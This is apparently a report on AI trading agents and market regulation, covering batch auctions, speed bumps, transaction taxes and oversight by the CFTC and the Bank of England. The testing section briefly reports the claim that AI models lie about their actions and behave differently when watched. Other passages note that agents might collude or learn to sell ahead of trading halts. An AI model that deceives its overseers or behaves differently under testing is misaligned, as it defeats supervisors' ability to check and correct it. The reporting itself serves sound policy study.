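*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of agent in October, using hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. All three were rewarded for profit adjusted for risk and trading costs. The "arbitrageur" received an extra penalty for risk and frequent trading, the "manipulator" a bonus for frequent trading, and the "herd-follower" a bonus for following recent price movements. Herd-followers had the most stress episodes, periods in which an agent lost more than 2% in an hour, but these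 were short, while manipulators had the fewest but longest. Arbitrageurs had the steadiest returns relative to risk.

These patterns come from one training run per setup, and Aldridge and colleagues judged them by looking at charts. In two of the three currencies, one version of the arbitrageur learned never to invest. More importantly, the agents traded separately at historical prices that their orders could not change. The "manipulator" therefore could not manipulate the market, and its long stress episodes were its own losses, not harm to other traders.

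## Market rules and taxes that could narrow the gap

A remedy has to match the source of the profit. A rule that ends races between fast traders won't stop anyone from profiting by learning a company's earnings a day early. A tax heavy enough to deter useless research may also deter research that leads a company to cancel a bad project.

### How a batch auction works

A batch auction is a market that collects orders over a short interval and fills them together at one price. Many stock exchanges already open and close the day with one. Budish, Cramton and Shim, who measured the race between futures and funds, proposed running them all day long, perhaps every tenth of a second:

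1. During the interval, the exchange accepts orders and cancellations but fills nothing.
2. When the interval ends, it adds up how many shares people would buy and how many they would sell at each possible price.
3. It chooses the price at which the two totals match, or come closest to matching.
4. Everyone who trades pays or receives that price. If there are too few shares to go round, the highest bids come first, and the exchange divides the shares or draws lots among equal bids.
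5. It publishes the result and carries unfilled orders over to the next auction, unless their owners withdraw them.

In the earlier example, three AI trading agents race to buy 10,000 shares that a slow trader is still offering at $100 after news has raised their value to $103.

| Agent | Order arrives after the news | Highest price it will pay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 microseconds | $102.90 |
| B | 41 microseconds | $102.95 |
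| C | 300 microseconds | $102.97 |

In a continuous market, Agent A gets the shares at $100 because its order arrived first, and gains $30,000. In a batch auction, all three orders arrive in the same interval, so the exchange compares their prices rather than their arrival times.

| Price | Shares people would buy | Shares people would sell |
|---|---|---|
| $100.00 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| $102.92 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
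| $102.96 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| $103.00 | 0 | 10,000 |

The totals match at $102.96. Agent C, the slowest agent, gets the shares because it bid the most, but it gains only $400. The slow trader receives the other $29,600.

Speed still matters if the news breaks just before an interval ends. But a 10-microsecond lead helps only if the news falls within a particular 10 microseconds out of 100,000, which happens one time in 10,000. Even if the lead then won the whole $30,000, it would be worth an average of $3 per race, so nobody would spend $9,000 on a faster connection.

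A market maker with fast software usually has time to cancel its offer before the auction. A language-model agent that takes ten seconds to read the news is too slow to cancel, but its owner still gets nearly the right price if at least two buyers compete for the shares.

Batch auctions do much less to limit profits from other sources. An agent that knows the news a minute early can buy in any of the 600 auctions before the announcement, from people who have no reason to ask for more than $100.

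### Taiwan's move to continuous trading

The best field evidence on batch auctions comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which replaced auctions held every five seconds with continuous trading on March 23, 2020. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, studied the 100 largest Taiwanese companies before and after the change. Because the pandemic arrived at the same time, they left out its worst months and compared each company with a similar one in South Korea.

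| Measure | Change after the switch, relative to South Korea |
|---|---|
| Market makers' losses to adverse selection | +36.4% |
| Market makers' other costs and profits | −10.9% |
| Spread that traders actually paid | +5.1% |
| Trading volume | +5.8% |
| Price volatility | +5.4% |

The theory of speed races predicts this increase in adverse selection. Market makers' other costs and profits fell, perhaps because they could now sell unwanted shares at any moment. Overall, the cost of buying and then selling $10,000 of shares rose by about $1.10 from an average of $22.40. That increase of about 5% is far smaller than the 17% saving that Aquilina and colleagues expect from ending latency arbitrage in London. Costs didn't change for the third of companies whose shares traded least.

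Continuous trading came with higher costs but did not clearly make prices more accurate. Of Indriawan and colleagues' four main measures of how efficiently prices absorb information, one improved and three showed no significant change.

Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reached the opposite conclusion about the same event, reporting lower spreads and more than twice as many shares on offer. Citadel Securities, a large market maker, has a stake in the answer. Part of the difference may come from measurement, since Indriawan and colleagues counted only shares on offer at the best prices and found slightly fewer. Their results also held when they compared different months, which is a good reason to trust them more.

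Five seconds is also much longer than a batch auction needs to end a race over microseconds. Shorter intervals might keep most of the protection while letting market makers adjust their holdings more often, but this can't be confirmed from Taiwan's experience.

### Batches on a blockchain

A blockchain adds transactions in blocks but carries out the transactions within each block one after another, and each trade changes the price for the next. Bots therefore compete for position within the block. Removing the advantage of going first requires a single price for everyone in the block, as in a batch auction.

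A sandwich attack makes no profit if both of the bot's trades are in the same batch as the user's, because the bot buys and sells at the same price.

Batching can also protect a pool's owners. In 2023, Andrea Canidio and Robin Fritsch described a pool that fills each batch at the price its formula will give once the batch is complete. In the earlier example, a bot gained $2.22 from a pool of 100 tokens and $10,000 after the price elsewhere rose to $103. In the batch design, competing bots buy 1.46 tokens for $150, or $103 each, and gain nothing because that matches the price elsewhere. This protection depends on competition, since a bot with no rivals could buy half as many tokens at about $101.50 each and keep $1.11.

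CoW Protocol already settles Ethereum users' trades in batches. Firms called solvers compete to find the best way to fill the orders, so its users also depend on competition. If only one solver can handle an unusual order, that solver has less reason to offer a good price.

### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a short delay between when an exchange receives an order and when it acts on it. Its effect depends on whose orders have to wait. Suppose news makes a market maker's offer too cheap. A fast trader's buy order reaches the exchange 40 microseconds after the news, and the market maker's cancellation arrives 45 microseconds after it.

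| | No delay | Everyone waits 350 microseconds | Only orders that take quotes wait 3 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange acts on the order to buy | 40 | 390 | 3,040 |
| Exchange acts on the cancellation | 45 | 395 | 45 |
| Who wins | Fast trader | Fast trader | Market maker |

Delaying all orders equally doesn't change which one arrives first. Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, note that a random delay for everyone could make matters worse, because traders would send many copies of each order, hoping one gets a short delay. Delaying only the orders that trade against existing quotes protects a market maker that can cancel within 3 milliseconds, but it wouldn't help a language-model agent that needs ten seconds.

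*Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) called the evidence from real exchanges mixed. Its own results support the distinction in the table. Le Moign's *Securing Passive Liquidity* (2024) reports that, in that study, delaying only the takers reduced investment in speed by 20%, while delaying everyone had no effect.

The American exchange IEX seems to contradict this. It delays visible orders on both sides by 350 microseconds, and Hu (2019), cited by Le Moign, found that spreads there fell by 1.8 to 2.9 basis points. But IEX updates the prices of certain hidden orders automatically, without a delay, so for those orders the delay works as it does in the last column of the table. Hidden orders made up about 80% of IEX's trading in 2017.

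*Adverse Selection, Speed Bumps and Asset Market Quality* studied Betfair, a betting exchange that has delayed bets for more than a decade, and found that longer delays led to narrower spreads, more money on offer and more betting.

On June 3, 2019, the German derivatives exchange Eurex introduced a 3-millisecond delay for orders to trade French share options against an existing quote. New quotes and cancellations were not delayed. Le Moign compared these options with French options on Euronext, a rival exchange with no such delay, for two months before and after the change. The quoted spread, which averages about 16% of an option's price, fell by about 1.6 percentage points on Eurex relative to Euronext. Trading volume fell by 5%, and there were fewer signs of very fast trading.

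Other evidence makes the benefit less certain. Over a slightly longer period, liquidity also improved on Euronext. Le Moign suggests that traders who moved there increased competition, but something else in mid-2019 could have helped both exchanges. For options that traded only on Eurex, the delay reduced fast trading without measurably improving liquidity. Eurex was still satisfied enough to extend the delay to all its share and index options by February 2022.

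### When a delay exposes an investor's order

A speed bump can backfire, as one did on the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha. On September 21, 2015, the exchange introduced a random delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds, exempting large orders that could only post an offer to trade, not accept an existing one. TSX said the delay would give traders time to cancel or reprice their quotes.

An exchange that delays orders can't tell a race winner from an ordinary investor, so it delays both. Suppose a fund wants 2,000 shares, and each of four exchanges offers 500 at $50.00. The fund sends an order to each exchange at the same time. Three fill their orders immediately, but the fourth, Alpha, holds its order for a short delay. A market maker on Alpha sees the other three trades, guesses that a large buyer is at work, and raises its price before the fund's last order gets through. The delay was meant to protect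 market makers from public news, but here it gives them time to react to the fund's own trades.

Chen and colleagues found evidence that market makers did this. Across all Canadian exchanges, the average quoted spread rose by 0.24 cents a share, and the spread traders paid rose by 0.17 cents. The increase was concentrated in expensive shares with few offers at each price, where an early warning is most valuable. Fast market makers on Alpha earned more, and slower ones did worse.

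*Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) studied the same event and found no meaningful change in trading costs across the market. Its regulatory data identified individual trading desks, so it could distinguish retail orders from institutional ones more reliably. It also found that the average trade on Alpha grew from 150 shares to 260, which benefited investors by letting them complete a purchase in fewer trades.

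The two studies disagree about the total cost but agree that splitting an order across exchanges is dangerous. Anderson and colleagues report that the heaviest users of Alpha sent orders to several exchanges at once less often, as we would expect if market makers could anticipate those orders. Alpha changed its fees on the same day it introduced the delay, which makes the delay's effect harder to isolate. A fixed delay would at least let a fund time its orders so that they all take effect together.

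### Why exchanges keep the race

Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) argue in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that an exchange would attract customers by introducing batch auctions if these saved investors money, and they explain why exchanges might still refuse to do so.

American stock exchanges earn little from trading itself, an average of one cent per 100 shares on each side of a trade. They earn far more from fast data feeds and other speed services. Budish and colleagues estimate this income at $675 million to $791 million in 2015 and project $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion for 2022.

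Suppose there are three identical exchanges and six fast trading firms, and speed races are worth $1 billion a year. In the model, the exchanges can collect less than 30% of that by selling speed, because the firms could take their business elsewhere.

| | Exchange that switches first | Each other exchange |
|---|---|---|
| All trade continuously | – | Up to $100 million a year |
| One holds batch auctions | At least $833 million a year | $0 |
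| All hold batch auctions | $0 | $0 |

The first exchange to switch would win all the trading and could charge for the savings it offered. But its rivals would copy it, and competition would then push its fees to zero. If copying took a month, the first exchange would earn about $70 million once and lose $100 million every year after that. All three exchanges therefore do better if none of them switches.

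Budish and colleagues conclude that a regulator may not need to force every exchange to switch. It could instead give the first exchange to switch temporary protection from imitators, or reduce the cost and risk of starting a new exchange. In this example, with an interest rate of 10%, about 15 months of protection would be enough. This figure assumes that investors move to the cheapest exchange at once. American rules help them do so, but real traders would probably take longer.

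Exchanges' choices fit the theory fairly well. Taiwan's exchange gained volume by giving up batch auctions. According to the abstract of a later version of the study, University of Technology Sydney's *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (2022), the gain came from arbitrage, while some other trading disappeared. Eurex, which adopted a speed bump, had less fast trading to lose than Euronext, which did not. By Le Moign's rough measure, fast trading made up 17% of volume on Eurex and 26% on Euronext. In 2021, the American exchange operator Cboe received permission to hold batch auctions on one of its smaller exchanges, but it planned to keep continuous trading there as well.

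Regulators have been cautious too. The chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission said in 2014 that she was wary of prescribing a trading speed. In October 2017, the commission's staff approved a Chicago Stock Exchange plan to delay orders that take liquidity, but the commission suspended it eight days later.

### What a flat transaction tax reaches

The economist James Tobin argued in 1978 for a tax on currency trades to discourage speculation. Such a tax is usually a fixed percentage of the amount traded. The table shows how a 0.2% tax would affect four kinds of trade, each worth $1,000. The first two use the figures from the race model, for a share priced at $100.

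| Trade | Expected gain before tax | Tax | Still worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a quote that is 10 cents too cheap | $1.00 | $2 | No |
| Making a market for a 1-cent charge | $0.10 | $2 | No |
| Buying before news that raises the price 3% | $30 | $2 | Yes |
| Ann's bet against Ben | $303 | $2 | Yes |

A low flat tax therefore stops traders who earn a little on each of many trades, whether they are racing or supplying liquidity. It barely affects traders with valuable foreknowledge or a strong mistaken belief. It could do more to curb agents that trade constantly for no good reason, although fees more than ten times as high didn't stop the agents on DXRG's first platform from trading.

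Governments that tax trades often exempt market makers or charge them a lower rate. In August 2012, France introduced a 0.2% tax on purchases of shares in French companies worth more than €1 billion. The tax exempted market makers and applied only to the net change in a buyer's holdings over the day. A firm that bought and sold the same shares before the close paid nothing, so most speed races went untaxed.

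Smaller French companies stayed untaxed, so economists could compare them with the taxed ones. Gunther Capelle-Blancard and Olena Havrylchyk found that the tax reduced trading volume but had no significant effect on volatility or on how far a trade moved the price. Jean-Édouard Colliard and Peter Hoffmann found that it did reduce liquidity and, in turn, market quality. Some shares moved from short-term to long-term investors, as supporters of the tax had hoped, but Colliard and Hoffmann found no sign that this improved prices.

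Italy followed in March 2013 with a tax on shares in companies worth at least €500 million. Giuseppe Cappelletti, Giovanni Guazzarotti and Pietro Tommasino found that spreads widened and prices became more volatile. Neither country's results suggest that a low flat tax makes markets work better, although France's suggest that the harm can be small.

Taiwan shows how a tax on market makers can raise trading costs for everyone else. Sellers there pay a 0.30% tax, while market makers pay 0.15%, or 15 basis points. In the months before Taiwan switched to continuous trading in 2020, the average spread was 22.4 basis points. Adverse selection accounted for 4.7 basis points and the tax for 15, leaving 2.7 for market makers' other costs and profits. The tax added about nine times as much to the spread as the increase in adverse selection after the switch.

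Most of that money is a transfer from traders to the government. The Taiwan Monthly, the exchange's magazine, reports that the tax raised NT$130.8 billion in the first 11 months of 2020. The tax causes a social loss when it deters trades that people would have made at a lower cost, which lowers *R* in the social-value sum.

### Reacting too much or too little to research

*(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices* (Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives, 2026) shows that people can trade too little on their information as well as too much. Supporters of transaction taxes usually assume that people trade too much, but when they trade too little, the right policy might be a subsidy.

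In the model, each trader decides how much to spend on research and receives an imperfect private signal of what an asset is worth. The traders then submit schedules listing how much they want to buy at each possible price. The supply of the asset varies unpredictably, and each additional unit costs more to hold than the last. Traders ignore two effects of their orders on other people.

If all traders responded more strongly to their signals, the price would contain more information, and everyone could make better choices. Traders respond too weakly because they don't take into account this benefit to others, which is the learning externality.

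When traders act on errors in their signals, their orders move the price, and other traders then buy more or less than they should. The change in payments is only a transfer, but the resulting misallocation of the asset is a real loss, called a pecuniary externality. Traders don't take this loss into account, so they respond too strongly to their signals.

The shape of the schedules shows which effect is larger. Traders are responding too strongly to their signals if they want less of the asset as its price rises, and too weakly if they want more because they treat a high price as good news.

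The table shows results from Pavan and colleagues' formulas for three markets, with the model's other quantities set to 1. A response of 0.31 means a trader buys 0.31 more units for each one-unit improvement in her signal.

| Market | Traders' response | Best response for society |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable supply, rough signals | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Predictable supply, rough signals | 0.14 | 0.16 |
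| Predictable supply, signals 100 times as precise | 0.68 | 0.64 |

In the first market, changes in supply make the price harder to interpret, so traders can learn little from each other and the pecuniary externality is larger. In the second, the price is easier to interpret, and society would gain if it reflected more of what traders know. In the third, traders have less to learn from the price because their research is better, and they again respond too strongly.

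The last comparison matters for AI, which makes research cheaper. In a March 2025 draft with the same title, Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2025) stated that as information gets cheaper, traders spend too much on research and trade too much on it. The abstract of the 2026 version omits this claim and refers to conditions under which traders do too much or too little. The third market supports the earlier claim in one case but also shows that the mistake can be small. The socially best response would recover less than 1% of the value that traders lose there to imperfect signals, and about 2% in the first market. These percentages depend on the numbers chosen and are calculated with research spending held fixed.

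### Why one tax can't correct both trading and research

If the quality of research were fixed, a regulator could correct trading with a tax of this form:

Tax = *k* × (units bought)² + *t* × amount spent − *s* × units bought

The squared term changes how strongly traders respond to their signals. In the first market in the table, *k* would be about 0.14, making the term a tax that quadruples when a trader buys twice as much. In the second market, *k* would be about −0.11, making the term a subsidy that grows with the order. The other two terms correct the response to the price and the average amount bought.

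Only one tax based on the price and each trader's own purchases makes people trade efficiently, so the regulator cannot adjust it to correct how much research traders do without making trading inefficient. Pavan and colleagues prove that, under this tax, traders almost always choose the wrong amount of research. They do too much when the pecuniary externality is larger and too little when the learning externality is larger.

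The proof depends on traders sharing some of their errors. If every trader's mistakes were independent, they would cancel out in the total, and better research would only keep individual traders from buying too much or too little. Traders and society would value that equally, so the trading tax would also produce the right amount of research. Shared mistakes move the price, and no trader considers how better research would reduce that harm. Agents that use the same language model probably share many of their errors, so the trading tax alone probably wouldn't lead to the right amount of research.

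Pavan and colleagues propose two remedies. In the first, a regulator that can verify research spending keeps the trading tax and adds a separate tax or subsidy on research. A trading firm's accounts would show what it paid for data and computers, but a regulator would struggle to tell how much of that money went toward improving forecasts. Jane Street's AI computing, for example, might also help it supply liquidity or manage risk.

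A regulator that can't verify traders' research can still influence it by making each trader's tax rate depend on how much all traders buy in total. Nobody knows this total when placing an order, but a trader with better information can predict it more accurately. If the rate rises with total purchases, a trader with good news can expect that others have good news too and that the rate will be high. This makes the news less valuable and so discourages research. To encourage research, the regulator can make the rate fall as total purchases rise. In either case, it can adjust the rest of the tax to keep trading efficient.

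Such a tax would be hard to run. The total in the formula is the traders' net purchases from everyone else, not the daily volume that exchanges publish, so the regulator would have to decide who counts as a trader. An owner could also avoid much of the squared term by splitting an order among several agents. An even split among ten would cut that term by 90%. A regulator that misjudged which externality was larger would make matters worse.

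A flat tax is much simpler, but in this model the best rate is zero. The problem comes from how traders respond to their signals and how much they value research, and the tax changes neither. It only distorts their response to the price, which was already right given how they respond to their signals.

Two of the model's assumptions limit how widely this result applies. The model's flat tax applies to net purchases, so short sellers receive money, whereas under most real taxes they would pay. The model also leaves out people like Ann and Ben, who bet because they disagree. A tax high enough to stop such bets could increase welfare, but a great deal of useful trading would stop before the tax got that high.

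Requiring traders to submit orders that don't depend on the price would remove both externalities. But traders then couldn't buy less when an asset turned out to be expensive, and Pavan and colleagues show that this loss can outweigh the gain. Even an ideal tax could leave either the traders or the asset's suppliers worse off, because it maximizes total welfare.

### Publishing facts earlier

The most direct way to reduce profit from foreknowledge is to publish information sooner. If a retailer publishes its earnings on the day its managers learn them instead of two weeks later, an AI trading agent has two weeks less to profit from a good forecast. Unlike a tax on research, earlier disclosure leaves the reward for discovery mostly intact, because it applies only to facts that someone already knows.

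Publishing company figures sooner would not eliminate the profit. Agents would try to predict the figures before the quarter ended, and companies that published in a hurry would make more mistakes. In Shimao's model, better analysis of public records leads traders to rely less on their own information. More public information can have the same effect, so prices may reflect fewer new facts.

Early news can also destroy insurance, through the Hirshleifer effect. Suppose 100 households live in a valley with a 20% chance of a June flood that would cost each $50,000. In April they can buy insurance at the fair price of $10,000, and each would pay up to $13,000, so insurance is worth $3,000 to each household. By March, a river agency can tell from the mountain snow whether the flood will come. A warning would let each household save $20,000 of belongings in a flood, which is worth $4,000 on average.

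| When the agency publishes | Value of insurance | Value of the warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| March, before households insure | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| May, after they insure | $300,000 | $400,000 | $700,000 |

The March announcement is still better than silence, but waiting until May is better than either, assuming that insured households still move their belongings. If households could not buy insurance, there would be no reason to wait. The best time to publish is therefore after people have had a chance to insure and before they have to act. That may not be possible, because people insure at different times. The agency's staff, or anyone who can forecast its announcement, could also profit from the delay.

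News released during continuous trading starts a race to trade on or cancel the quotes it makes stale. If an agency or company instead publishes in the evening, after the exchange has closed, traders have all night to read the news, and the opening auction sets a single price from their orders.

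## Oversight of autonomous trading agents

Batch auctions and taxes change the market that an AI trading agent enters. Authorities can also regulate the agent itself, by deciding how much it may trade, who answers for its mistakes and who can switch it off. As of early December 2026, American and British authorities were still mostly studying the question. The European Union had binding rules, but it had written them for older kinds of trading software.

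### The American derivatives forum

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and other derivatives in the United States. The CFTC (2026) announced a series of public roundtables on new financial technology and held the first on October 28. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026), one session was to cover which of the agency's requirements might apply when an AI agent trades for somebody else, but the agenda announced no decision.

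CFTC chairman Michael Selig gave the example of a refrigerator that earns rewards on ether and puts them toward groceries. He used it to ask whether the developer should have to register, who is responsible for what the agent does, and how a regulator could find the customer behind its trades, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026). Current rules are based on the assumption that the regulator can identify everyone in the market and the role each one plays.

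Selig thought agents might give small traders and businesses risk management that only institutions have now, which would add to *R* in the social-value sum. He also warned that agents could make unexpected choices when markets shift, that agents built on similar models might trade alike, and that their speed could make markets harder to police. He promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for comments, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* reports that he has also indicated the CFTC may write rules for AI in trading and financial advice.

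Such rules would not reach an agent that only buys shares, as Robinhood's did at launch, because the Securities and Exchange Commission regulates those.

### How the Bank of England's concern grew

In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told lawmakers that the Bank saw no systemic risk yet from AI in financial markets. He said that if the Bank found a problem, it would tend to raise it first with the firms and then with regulators (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Parliament's Treasury Committee called the authorities' approach "wait-and-see". In an April 2026 letter, the Bank rejected that description and said it was simulating the risks, including herding, in which many agents trade the same way at once (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

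At a conference in Portugal at the end of June, Bank of England Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden told central bankers to expect more surprises, because the length of software task that AI could complete was doubling every seven months in 2019 and every four months by 2024 (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). According to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*, she also argued that existing frameworks were not designed for autonomous agents and that a person could not realistically check everything an agent does.

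According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026), trading firms were using more autonomous forms of AI mainly for research, coding and surveillance. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee noted that firms might start to rely on AI more directly for trading decisions if it outperformed older models in tests. The committee also asked whether regulators could see what agents were doing together and intervene in time. To study this, the Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios.

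*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that by November Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups, according to the November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The committee still considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions to be limited. In the Bank's October survey, 46% of firms had agents that could act within set restrictions and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

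The committee's most important point was that agents could destabilize a market even if each one worked as intended. Suppose 10,000 agents each sell everything on one day in 1,000. If they do so independently, about ten sell on a typical day and nobody notices. If they all use the same model and react to the same headline, all 10,000 sell on the same day and none sell on the other 999. A supervisor who inspected a single agent would find the same record in both cases.

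### Rules in Europe and international standards

Since January 2018, European Union law has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to test their software, limit its orders, monitor it and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Exchanges must also be able to halt trading. The law defines algorithmic trading broadly enough to include a firm's AI trading agent, but the duties on investment firms don't apply to households that use such agents.

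The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the largest economies, consulted in June 2026 on 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly. The topics include management oversight, testing and incident handling. The board cannot enforce the practices, so their effect depends on national authorities.

### Testing and limits on orders

Before an agent trades large sums, its developer can test it on past prices, then in a simulated market, then with a small account. These tests can catch faulty software and strategies that fail in a crash.

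The best-known case for thorough oversight is Knight Capital, an American broker that installed new trading software incorrectly in 2012. On August 1, the software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Much of that loss was a transfer to whoever traded with Knight. The social loss was smaller and came from distorted prices and the work of rescuing the firm.

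Testing is much less likely to catch rare failures. If an agent fails disastrously on one day in 1,000, a test lasting 250 trading days has a 78% chance of missing it. An AI agent may also behave differently in a test. According to Now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026), Breeden compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and act differently when watched. Testing an agent alone on historical prices also doesn't show how it would affect a market or react to rivals. Project Logos could help with that, though a simulated market may differ from a real one in important ways.

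A broker can limit an agent's orders without understanding how the agent works. The broker's computer checks each order before it reaches the exchange and rejects it if it is too large, too far from the last price, or one of too many in a minute. The broker can also cap the agent's total position. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight Capital $12 million in 2013 for lacking adequate controls like these, and a working cap would have prevented most of the firm's trading losses.

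A limit on borrowing would protect customers in particular. An agent whose position is five times as large as the money behind it loses everything if the price moves 20% the wrong way. If the position is only twice as large, the price has to move 50%. Forced closures caused most of the gross losses on DXRG's second platform, where positions were typically five times as large as the money behind them, so a lower limit would probably have helped there. But a badly designed limit can trap an agent in a losing position, so limits should allow orders that reduce a position.

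### Responsibility and records

Breeden argued that humans must be responsible for AI models. A regulator could require a named person or firm to answer for each agent's actions and pay for certain errors. This matters because the people harmed by a flaw often can't fix it. Suppose a flaw gives each of 10,000 customers a 1% chance of losing $1,000. Each customer's expected loss is $10, too little to justify investigating the software. If customers bear all the losses, the developer has little reason, apart from its reputation, to spend $20,000 on a fix that would spare them $100,000 in total expected losses.

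British banks must already name senior managers responsible for particular areas, and regulators can fine those managers. This approach is largely untested as a way to make trading agents safer. Several parties may share the blame for a bad trade, including the customer who wrote the instruction, the broker, the agent's developer and the company that trained the model. The Financial Policy Committee lists accountability, liability and compensation among the unresolved questions, according to Business Quarter.

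Assigning blame for a trading agent's actions requires a record of what happened. A useful record would include the customer's instruction, the model version, the information the model received, and the time of every order and cancellation. Regulators have long used order records to detect manipulation, for example when a trader repeatedly places large orders and cancels them after the price moves.

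The broker should record an agent's inputs and orders directly, because the agent's own explanation is weaker evidence and may not describe what produced the trade. Even perfect records might not expose collusion that agents learn by trial and error, since the agents in Dou and colleagues' simulations had no plan to record. A supervisor could learn more by repeating Tran and Yu's test of how agents react when a rival trades aggressively.

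### Circuit breakers and shutdown powers

A circuit breaker halts trading after a large price movement. American stock markets stop for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, stop again at 13%, and close for the rest of the day at 20%. The pause gives people time to check whether there is a reason for the fall, and buyers time to arrive.

The evidence on trading halts is mixed. During the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, an automatic five-second pause in S&P 500 futures came just before prices began to recover. But in January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that closed the market after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in four days, and regulators then suspended it. One explanation is that investors rushed to sell before a halt could stop them, which trading agents could easily learn to do too.

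Shutdown powers are more selective. A broker can withdraw an agent's access and cancel its waiting orders, and European firms must be able to do the same with their algorithms. Seers (2026) reports that Breeden raised the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

No market has tried a kill switch aimed at AI agents, and it could do harm. Suppose an agent buys $1 million of futures and is about to sell $1 million of a fund that tracks the same index. A shutdown between the two trades would leave the agent with a $1 million bet on the index instead of an almost riskless position. If agents supply much of the market's liquidity, stopping them all at once would remove buyers when sellers need them most. A regulator would also have to know which orders came from AI agents, so Selig's question about identification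 applies here too. On a blockchain, there may be no broker who can withdraw an agent's access.

### An agent that passes every check

None of these measures addresses wasteful research. The agent that buys shares a minute before good news would comply with all of them, even though the $12,000 its owner spent on a forecast is a loss to society.

| Safeguard | What a supervisor would find |
|---|---|
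| Testing | The agent does what its owner intended |
| Named responsibility | The owner accepts responsibility and can pay for errors |
| Records | The forecast came from lawful public data |
| Limits on orders | The order is within the agent's limits |
| Circuit breaker | The price change is too small to trigger a halt |
| Shutdown power | It works, but nobody has a reason to use it |

Insider-trading law bans some ways of profiting from foreknowledge. A director can't buy shares the day before announcing good results. But an owner whose agent predicts those results from satellite photographs usually breaks no law, even though the profit may be just as useless to society.

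One of Breeden's suggestions could in principle go further. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes her asking whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. She raised this as a protection against instability, and it seems best suited to that, since a developer can penalize an agent for selling into a falling market. Penalizing useless research would be much harder, because the agent would have to know whether anyone outside the market would use the price. Owners would also prefer a competing agent that pursued only profit, unless the rule applied to everyone.

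### Should regulators judge what is useful?

In March 2026, CFTC chief Selig said that the agency does not decide what people should trade and would focus on fraud and manipulation (Chmiel, 2026, *CFTC Chief Just Said "We Do Not Decide What You Should Trade"*).

Regulators have good reason to be modest about judging which trades are socially useful. Three agents might place identical-looking orders for the same shares at the same moment, one to diversify a pension, one because it has found a neglected company with a promising project, and one because it expects good earnings tomorrow. The second agent's research is useful only if its effect on the price later helps somebody make a better decision, and nobody can know whether it will when the order arrives.

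Regulators also make serious mistakes about which traders are harmful. In February 2019, Germany's financial regulator banned new bets against the payments company Wirecard after press reports of accounting fraud and a fall in its shares. The traders betting against Wirecard turned out to be closer to the truth than the regulator, because the company collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist.

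The opposing view is that a regulator doesn't have to be right every time. Suppose firms propose 1,000 research projects costing $12,000 each. Of these, 300 would each prevent a $50,000 mistake outside the market, and the other 700 would be useless. If all go ahead, society gains a net $3 million. Now suppose a regulator reviews every proposal and blocks those it considers useless.

| How often the regulator is right | Gain to society, before the cost of the reviews |
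|---|---|
| 55% | $2.5 million |
| 60% | $3.5 million |
| 80% | $7.4 million |

A regulator that is right more than about 58% of the time improves on letting everything through, but only if it decides before firms spend money on research. If it blocks trades instead, the $12 million spent on research is already gone. A regulator that is right 80% of the time would then save nothing by blocking the useless trades and would lose $3 million by blocking 60 useful ones, which cancels the entire gain. Blocking trades could still help if it discouraged firms from starting useless research, but they would first have to predict how the regulator would judge it.

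Judging whole categories of trading is more practical than judging single trades. Until 2000, American exchanges that wanted to list a new futures contract had to show that the contract served an economic purpose, such as hedging. In 2013, the legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl proposed that a new agency should approve financial products only if people were likely to use them more for insurance than for gambling. A regulator can also conclude, without examining each trade, that a race to trade ten microseconds sooner is useless. But "AI research" is far too broad a category to judge this way, since an agent can use the same satellite photographs to predict tomorrow's earnings or to reveal that a company's factory doesn't exist.

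### What supervisors would need to measure

Supervisors could learn much more about the gap between private gain and social value without judging individual trades, but they would need data that current surveys of AI use don't provide.

| Data | What it would help measure |
|---|---|
| Failed orders and cancellations | How many traders compete for the same profit |
| Identifiers for each agent, its owner and its underlying model | Who wins and loses, and how many agents may react alike |
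| Time between each trade and the public news it anticipated | How much profit comes from a short head start |
| Spending on data, computing and staff, by purpose | The resources used up, *C* |

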